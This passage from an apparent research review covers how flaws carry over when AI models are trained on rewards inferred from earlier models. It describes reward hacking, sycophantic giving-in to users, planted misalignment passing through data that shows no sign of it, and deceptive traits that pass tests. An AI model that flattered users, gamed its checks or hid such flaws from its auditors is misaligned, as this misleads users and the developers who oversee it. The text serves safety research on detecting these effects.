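Here δ is the size of the chance bias that starts the process, s measures how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. Doubling s cuts the safe number of problems to roughly a quarter.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse entirely, and putting it back caused collapse again. A bonus for keeping the overall mix of answers varied stopped the model from drifting towards one answer everywhere, but another shared pattern then took over and accuracy still suffered.

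Tone, length and confidence are shared habits in this sense, because they affect the answers to almost every prompt. If a chain amplifies its inferred reward, these habits may drift before topic-specific ones do. If a developer corrects one of them, as Chen and colleagues corrected length, another could take its place.

### Loops that last longer

Some loops without labelled answers do better. In *MM-Zero* (2026), models create their own visual problems and learn to solve them. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising in the fifth. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions that another model writes, and its gains became marginal or stopped after the second round.

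New prompts can help a model keep improving over repeated rounds of training, even if nobody supplies the answers. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model for geospatial reasoning over six rounds. On a fixed set of queries, each round helped less than the last. When the researchers doubled the data with new queries for each version, later versions still improved substantially. The new queries added information about the tasks the model might face, but not about how it should respond to them.

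A small amount of labelled data at the start can also help. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the loop began with some labelled problems, and the model's labels for new problems became more accurate over three rounds.

These results show that a closed or nearly closed loop does not always fail immediately. But none of the experiments ran for more than about six rounds, and all of them used tasks where a capable model can often work out the correct answer from what it already knows. As with weak-to-strong generalisation, that advantage is much weaker when the model is learning values.

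### Fresh labels in every round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a loop that receives new evidence in each round. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters. In each of four rounds, the latest language model (410 million parameters) generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a small reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on these labels, then trained a language model on the small model's scores. They ran almost every version with eight random seeds.

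The first round showed ordinary overoptimisation. At a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting checkpoint, the language model's score from the large reward model dropped sharply and became negative. After four rounds, versions that restarted from the original checkpoint still scored above zero at that distance. With pooled labels, the gap between the small and large reward models' scores narrowed over the rounds. For most methods the gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

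Fresh labels help because they cover the answers that the latest model writes. Suppose the small reward model scores confident nonsense too highly and the latest model has learned to produce it. The next batch of answers will contain a lot of confident nonsense, the rater will mark it down, and the new reward model will learn from those labels. A reward inferred from the latest model's behaviour would instead encourage confident nonsense.

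Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, but by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large. When Wolf and colleagues drew a sample of constant size from all rounds, the results were only slightly better than with the latest labels alone. The amount of evidence therefore seems to have mattered more than the mixture of old and new.

This fits Aouad and colleagues' formula, in which the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 raises the achievable gain by about 5%, but going from 3,000 to 4,000 raises it by less than 2%. We would therefore expect gains to flatten after three rounds even if nothing had gone wrong.

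Combining the reward models from different rounds was less useful than pooling the labels. When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their weights did no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or training the language model on the lowest score that any of them gave approached the results from pooled labels by the fourth round.

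The choice of starting point for each round's language model made a large difference:

| Starting point | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | Most robust, with the least overoptimisation |
| Blend of the previous round's starting and final weights | Improved steadily on average but did not catch up; the worst runs did not recover |
| Latest model | Overoptimised again in round 2; average true score did not exceed zero in rounds 3 and 4 |

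The models in the last row failed despite fresh labels in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the models' answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes gives, so a better reward does little for a model that has settled on one kind of bad answer. New evidence can therefore fix the reward when it is already too late to save the model.

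Restarting from a clean checkpoint helps less in a chain of inferred rewards than it did in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. There, all that carried over from a bad model was a set of answers that the rater had marked as good or bad. In a chain, the developer can discard the bad model's weights but still infers the next reward from its behaviour. Restarting therefore protects the successor only if the reward also draws on other evidence.

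The experiment is a favourable case in some ways. Its rater was a single model that always applied the same standard, whereas human raters disagree and can share biases. The language models were also tiny by current standards.

### Converging on the verifier

If the source of outside evidence has its own bias, repetition gradually transfers that bias to the model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved this for a simple case. A linear model with coefficients θ generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each data point, and the next model fits only the accepted points. The verifier accepts an outcome y for input x if

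|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

The coefficients θ_c are the verifier's centre, its best estimate of how x relates to y. The radius r sets how strict the verifier is, and σ_c allows for ordinary noise. Rejected points tend to lie far from the verifier's predictions, so each round of filtering pulls the next model towards θ_c.

Yi and colleagues proved that the expected squared distance between the model and θ_c shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, apart from sampling noise. If the number of accepted points keeps growing, the noise vanishes and the model converges to θ_c from any starting point. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but still to θ_c.

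The model's estimates can improve for a few rounds before they get worse. Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10, the verifier's centre is 11 and the first model's estimate is 7. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's centre, the next estimates are 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75, and they continue towards 11. The error falls from 3 to zero in two rounds, then climbs back towards 1. A developer who stopped testing after the second round would conclude that the process works perfectly. If the verifier's centre were 15 instead, the error would eventually approach 5, which is larger than the initial error of 3.

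Filtering also reduces random error, so a slightly biased verifier can help at first even when the original model is unbiased. Here too, the gain levels off or reverses as the verifier's bias builds up in the model.

Yi and colleagues found similar patterns in other kinds of model. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. In each round, a classifier trained on real and generated digits kept the 10% it rated most realistic. When the classifier was trained on 60,000 real digits, picture quality improved quickly and then levelled off. On a measure where lower is better, the best result was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 digits. When the classifier was trained on less real data, quality levelled off earlier or declined, and with no filter it degraded severely.

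In a test with a small language model, the verifier kept the 12.5% of the model's news summaries that best matched human-written ones. Over 15 rounds, the model improved and then stabilised. Without the filter, its score stayed close to where it started.

An inferred reward can serve as the verifier, but the result depends on how often the developer infers it. If every generation trains against one reward, inferred once from the first teacher, Yi and colleagues' result suggests that the chain will settle on whatever behaviour that reward scores highest. Random errors from other sources fade, but the bias in that first reward becomes permanent.

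If the developer infers a new reward from each model, the verifier's centre moves with the chain. We can extend the example to show the difference. Let e be the model's error, let c be the error in the verifier's centre, and let ρ be the share of the distance that remains after each round:

new e = ρ · e + (1 − ρ) · c

With a fixed verifier, e settles at c. But a reward inferred from the latest model inherits that model's error and may add a bias b of its own, so c = e + b. Substituting this gives

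new e = e + (1 − ρ) · b

The old error never shrinks, and each generation adds to it. With b = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the error grows by 0.5 per generation without limit. Yi and colleagues stabilised the loop in their experiments with a verifier whose judgements did not depend on the model it was checking.

### How much evidence, and of what kind

The same example gives a rough answer to how much outside evidence a chain needs. Suppose unbiased outside evidence has weight w when the developer constructs each reward, and the latest model's behaviour has the rest. The error in the verifier's centre is then c = (1 − w)(e + b), and the model's error settles at

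b · (1 − w) / w

| Weight of outside evidence | Error in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | No limit |
| 1% | 99b |
| 5% | 19b |
| 20% | 4b |
| 50% | b |

Any constant share of outside evidence keeps the error below a fixed limit, much as a constant share of real data did in Fu and colleagues' analysis. But if the share is small, that limit is far too high to be useful. The calculation also assumes that outside evidence corrects every error in proportion to its weight, which experiments show can be too optimistic.

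Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, added correct answers to majority-vote training. They trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems and compared several ways of choosing which 20% of the problems should receive correct answers, including random choice and a method of their own. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of problems:

| | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
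|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% correct answers, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% correct answers, chosen by their method | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Correct answers for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Providing correct answers for a random fifth of the problems barely helped, and training still collapsed. Wrong majority votes on the other problems kept pushing the model in the wrong direction. When the researchers removed only the wrong votes, training remained stable, so these votes were the main cause of the collapse.

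Their selection method, CARE, uses two small classifiers. One estimates whether the majority answer to a problem is right. The other predicts how much a correct answer to each doubtful problem would change the training signal. CARE keeps the most trustworthy majority answers, uses correct answers for the problems where they would change the signal most, and discards the rest. For the largest model, this recovered nearly nine-tenths of the difference between using majority votes and using correct answers throughout. For the smallest model, CARE needed correct answers to 40% of the problems to match using correct answers for all of them.

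Discarding unreliable rewards was a large part of the benefit. Even when the labeled problems were chosen at random, the model did better when it trained on them alone than when it also trained on majority votes for the remaining problems. The equivalent for an inferred reward would be to skip the prompts where it is least reliable. A developer might find some of these by comparing rewards inferred from different generations and asking people to label the prompts where the rewards conflict. This would not reveal errors that all the generations share, so people should also label some prompts chosen in other ways.

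Outside evidence need not come from people if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. He et al. tested this with a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model also checked its own solutions, which only requires working out the arithmetic. About 200 steps into training, its checks became less accurate as it found wrong solutions that passed, but their accuracy recovered and the model's true success rate kept rising. The method depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

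In many cases, there is no such shortcut for checking honesty. Checking whether an agent has hidden a fault can take as much work as looking for the fault independently, and the model doing the checking may share the tendency to overlook it. Human labels on the latest model's answers are the closest match to what worked for Wolf and colleagues, particularly if developers add them to the old labels and train each successor from a clean checkpoint.

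The outside evidence also has to bear on the trait being checked. Mathematical answers and software tests can keep reasoning from becoming distorted over generations, but they don't show whether a model flatters its users. A developer could take half the training signal from them and still have no outside evidence about flattery.

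## Whether flaws that tests miss pass to the successor

If a teacher has a fault that no test measures, the developer has no reason to change the reward, and the fault may pass to the successor. Experiments since 2025 show that a fault can pass even when the training text contains no sign of it.

### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning. They gave a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the numbers. That copy came to prefer owls. Numbers, code and written reasoning from a misaligned model passed on misalignment in the same way, as Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues recount in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026).

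The effect varies in size. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, retested Cloud and colleagues' design on Qwen2.5-7B with multiple-choice questions about five animals. Compared with a control, preference for the target animal rose by 6.5 points for cats, 4.6 for pandas and 1.4 for lions.

Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices instead of the original weights. But Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) got stronger transfer in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* by training only the table that turns tokens into numbers. Two Llama models that had barely responded to the usual method then picked up the trait. A developer who sees no transfer with one training method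 therefore can't assume the data are clean.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the cause, which shows that one small enough training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's (*Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, 2026). The proof assumes that both models start from the same weights and, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, covers only a single step.

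A short calculation suggests that the same holds for a log-ratio reward. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ_T the teacher's weights, and let g(y) be the direction in weight space that makes answer y more likely fastest. If the teacher has changed only slightly, its log-ratio for y is about g(y) · (θ_T − θ₀). A reinforcement learning step moves the successor by a learning rate η times the average of log-ratio × g(y), taken over the successor's own answers. Multiplying that step by the teacher's change gives

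step · (θ_T − θ₀) ≈ η × average of (log-ratio)²

A square cannot be negative, so the successor moves towards the teacher on any prompts where the log-ratio isn't zero. If the two models start from different weights, their g(y) differ and the product can have either sign. The result doesn't determine how far the successor moves, or whether a particular trait will show in its behaviour.

### From the teacher's text to the teacher's scores

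Askin and colleagues tested on-policy distillation, which amounts to training on an inferred reward at a scale of 1. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B to give bad answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. Each copy then taught a fresh copy of the original model, using either harmless prompts on many subjects or mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of answers that an AI judge rated as coherent but misaligned:

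| | Varied harmless prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Student fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Student after on-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Student matched to all the teacher's token probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Teacher | 83.3 | 83.3 |

The student in the third row never saw any of the teacher's text. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-14B, another model removed the student's misaligned answers before each update. This discarded 15% to 20% of the answers but did not change the student's final misalignment. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found that on-policy distillation passes on a harmless preference for lions in a model with 160 million parameters.

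Mathematics prompts passed on much less of the flaw, even though there were more than six times as many of them. Using a chain only to transfer reasoning skills is therefore less risky than using it to transfer general behaviour.

These figures also suggest that an unnoticed flaw might fade. Measured in log-odds, on-policy distillation passed on 79% of the teacher's shift with varied prompts and 36% with mathematics prompts. If every generation passed on the same share, misalignment would fall from 83% to 37% after three generations with varied prompts, and to 8% with mathematics prompts. But a reward scale of 1.25 would cancel almost all of this fading with varied prompts, because 1.25 × 0.79 is 0.99. A developer who raised the scale to preserve the teacher's good behaviour would also preserve the flaw.

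Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, went further by removing meaning from the students' answers, which contained only invented words or numbers. The students were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each student's judge was a copy of the same model that preferred one animal. The judge scored each string by its log-likelihood, and reinforcement learning used that score as the reward. The researchers also trained a second student under a judge that preferred another animal, so that they could subtract any change the two runs shared.

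Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of model, judge, type of string and pair of animals. Two failed a preliminary check, and 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate. The judge for an animal favoured strings that shared letters with its name, or numbers of a certain size. These habits were unrelated to liking the animal, but they happened to push the student's weights towards that preference. When they removed the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared.

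The effects were small. Where transfer occurred, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 2% to 18% between the paired students, and the answers they gave seldom changed.

Kim and Choi then used judges biased toward rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six of twelve combinations showed transfer, but in two of them the student moved away from the judge's bias. Hidden errors that change direction like this would partly cancel over a chain of models instead of accumulating.

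Magistrali and colleagues ran two rounds. Their judge scored number sequences by how much more likely they became when it was told to love an animal, which is a log-ratio. The best and worst sequences for each prompt formed a preference pair. To measure the effect, the researchers compared students trained on these pairs with students trained on the same pairs reversed:

| Gap between normal and reversed training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
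|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, round 1 | 1.22 | 2.26 | 1.35 |
| Fine-tuning, round 2 | 1.92 | 3.72 | 1.92 |
| Direct Preference Optimization, round 1 | 13.34 | 13.24 | 1.36 |
| Direct Preference Optimization, round 2 | 8.24 | 9.58 | 0.18 |

The strengthening highlighted in the paper's abstract occurred only with fine-tuning. With the stronger method, the effect shrank for all three animals. The same biased judge also scored both rounds. These experiments show that hidden traits can pass through an inferred reward once. They do not show that the traits grow with each successive model, because none of the experiments inferred a new reward from the student and used it to train a third model.

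### A flaw that nobody planted

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the trait. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a similar effect in the real training of OLMo 3, an open model. They asked it factual questions it could answer, then told it that it was wrong. It gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. Later reinforcement learning on checkable answers did not lower that rate.

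For half of the main preference data, OLMo's developers paired an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, and treated the large model's answer as the better one. The reward that best explains these labels is the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to an answer. The large model writes better answers, but it also gives in to users 22.5 times as often, so this reward also favours giving in.

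To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation among students. A student trained on the original Qwen pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the labels cut this to 0.6%.

Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had flagged barely helped.

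Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain how harmless examples can together give a model a trait. They treat each example and trait as a vector, and an example promotes a trait slightly if the two point in roughly the same direction. Suppose each comparison pushes a model 0.01 units towards flattery and 1 unit in a random direction. The steady pushes add up faster than the random ones, as with errors repeated over generations. After 250,000 comparisons, the push towards flattery totals 2,500 units and the random drift about 500.

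Aden-Ali and colleagues used this idea to select ordinary preference data that made a model answer in Spanish, although the original dataset contained no Spanish. An inferred reward applies the same slight bias to every answer it scores, so these small pushes can accumulate.

### Which flaws grow

A flaw that weakens with each successor will eventually fade, so flaws that training amplifies are more dangerous. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) offers the broadest evidence on which flaws get amplified. Consistency training teaches a model to agree with itself, using its own outputs in place of human labels. Africa and Mani planted four flaws in open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied seven consistency training methods.

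One flaw was reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in a task's scoring. Another was broad misalignment caused by training on bad advice. A third was reliance on irrelevant words in restaurant reviews, and the last was sycophancy, in this case confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The last two columns give the average change in percentage points under the methods that train a model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without one. One matches the model's internal activations and the other its answers:

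| Planted flaw | Runs in which it decreased | Matching activations | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Irrelevant words | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani suggest that making the model more consistent reinforced sycophancy because sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, but disrupted reward hacking because it took many forms. Selecting or revising answers seems to have caused much of the harm. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points when the researchers trained models on one plain answer per prompt, but rose by 7.8 points when the model first revised its answers.

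One of the seven consistency training methods is similar to training on an inferred reward, though not the same. It generates three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability, which several of the rewards described earlier are also based on. Sycophancy decreased in only 15% of runs with that method. A reward inferred from behaviour also best captures what a teacher does reliably, so the successor should be more likely to inherit a steady habit of flattery than an occasional exploit.

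Ordinary alignment training offered some protection. Across the methods that generate new training answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained before the flaw was planted, but fell by 0.2 in their instruction-tuned versions. Consistency training also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, which someone checking only for the planted flaws would have missed. On a separate test scored from 0 to 1, average compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it increased in 489 of 494 runs.

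### When the tests themselves favour the flaw

Developers usually test a successor before using it as a teacher, often with another model as the judge. Such a judge can favour models related to it, a tendency called preference leakage. Magistrali and colleagues cite earlier evidence that model judges prefer their own answers and text that resembles their training data. Kim and Choi found that when the judge came from the same base model as the student, its scores correlated at 0.98 to 1.00 with the student's own log-likelihoods.

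A score of that kind mostly measures how much a text resembles what the successor would write. If the first teacher audits its own descendants, it may therefore rate favorably the faults they inherited from it. A judge from another model family avoids some of this bias, but not for flaws that many families share. For example, Blank and colleagues found that larger models often gave in to users more than smaller ones did in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families.

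Testing can also make matters worse if developers train several candidates and keep whichever scores best. Eicher (2026) explored this with a computer simulation in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model is a collection of beliefs, each with a true value and a test signal. A deceptive belief does harm but scores well. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation.

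If the test signal is unrelated to true value, a quarter of the beliefs are deceptive at the start, meaning that they score well but are harmful. Selection raised this share to about 35% on average, because it removes beliefs that score badly, and half of those that score well are harmful. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained.

In another version, Eicher drew the beliefs from three clusters, labelled benign, neutral and deceptive. With 10% of beliefs in the deceptive cluster, the final share of deceptive beliefs was about 32%. Those figures overstate the increase, because the neutral cluster also contained slightly harmful beliefs that scored well, so the true starting share was above 10%.

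Adding random changes between generations let the models reach much higher test scores without increasing their true value. Rewriting the tests to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and true value fell slightly. Making the test signal track true value more closely over time cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. Combining both measures with random changes cut it by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering test scores.

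Under its assumptions, Eicher's simulation shows that selecting on a poor test can increase hidden harm. Eicher chose the proportion of flaws that score well, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are in real models. The simulated beliefs are also independent of each other and copied exactly from one generation to the next, whereas training on an inferred reward changes many behaviours at once. The simulation is most useful as a warning that passing the same test for many generations is weak evidence of safety.

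### Subtracting the reference, changing the base and inspecting the reward

A hidden trait can pass to the student even when developers try to block it with a log-ratio, which subtracts whatever the teacher already preferred before reward training. In Kim and Choi's experiments, subtracting a neutral judge's score would remove 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect, but the trait is in what remains. When they subtracted the starting model's score in one of their combinations, the student moved only about a sixth as far overall, yet the trait still passed.

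Subtraction can create a problem when the reference model is better than the teacher in some respect. OLMo became sycophantic because the smaller Qwen model gave in to users less often than the larger one. An earlier checkpoint of the teacher is a safer reference, though flaws from reward training remain.

A new base model seems to offer better protection, at least against traits hidden in meaningless data. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 valid combinations when the judge came from a different model family than the student. They also found none in 16 combinations with larger judges, some from the student's own family. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models.

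A new base model gives weaker protection when the training data is ordinary language. Training on Qwen's answers made OLMo 3 sycophantic, and a Llama-based model's rate of sycophancy more than doubled when Blank and colleagues trained it on similar pairs. Hu and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to select preference data that promoted sycophancy or misalignment, and student models from unrelated families showed the effects. This may be because ordinary conversations carry associations that most models share, whereas numbers carry quirks specific to one model. Developers infer alignment rewards mainly from conversations, so they should not rely on a new base model to block hidden flaws.

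A reward model also inherits values from the base model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, Gemma-based models tended to favour words like "love" and Llama-based ones words like "freedom". The difference appeared even when the preference data and training were identical. A developer who fits an explicit reward model on a new base in each generation may therefore add a new bias every time.

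The remaining defence is to inspect the reward before using it. Rewards built from a few named features are easy to read, as Wiliński and colleagues showed with length, but they cannot reveal a fault that none of the features describes. Christian and colleagues found a way to inspect a log-ratio directly, by scoring every token in the vocabulary as an answer to a question about values. The plain log-ratio gave extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would use, so they weighted it by the average of the two models' probabilities:

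½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities before and after the change. They tested the weighted score on a model they had fine-tuned to favour ten words about authority, and it recovered those words better than the alternatives did. A drawback is that the score would be close to zero for the tokens in Fang and colleagues' example, which had a combined probability of one in a million but could take over half of the successor's output.

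Kim and Choi propose checking a judge against a list of named traits before training, by measuring whether its scores would push the student towards each one. In their tests of rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the three combinations with the weakest predicted push showed no transfer at any point in training. Two of the other nine never clearly showed transfer, so a stronger predicted push did not guarantee it. Developers could also measure how often the teacher and the reference model show each trait, which was enough to predict much of the sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' students, but both checks cover only traits that someone has thought to look for.

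Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for an instruction that would make an unmodified model behave as the training data suggest. It first finds the instruction as a string of numbers, then puts it into words. On number sequences from teacher models that favored a particular animal, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, including when the sequences contained no visible clue. It also worked on preference data selected to promote sycophancy or misalignment. For almost every student model, at least one of three attempts produced an instruction from which an AI auditor could usually identify the trait. Randomly chosen data almost never led to a false alarm.

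A developer could use an inferred reward to label pairs of answers, then run the same search on those pairs. Nobody has tried this on a reward inferred from a finished model, and Hu and colleagues studied only data that they knew contained a hidden trait. They warn that one instruction may capture only the strongest effect in a dataset. If the reward mostly favors helpful answers, the search might return a description of a helpful assistant and miss a slight tendency to flatter.
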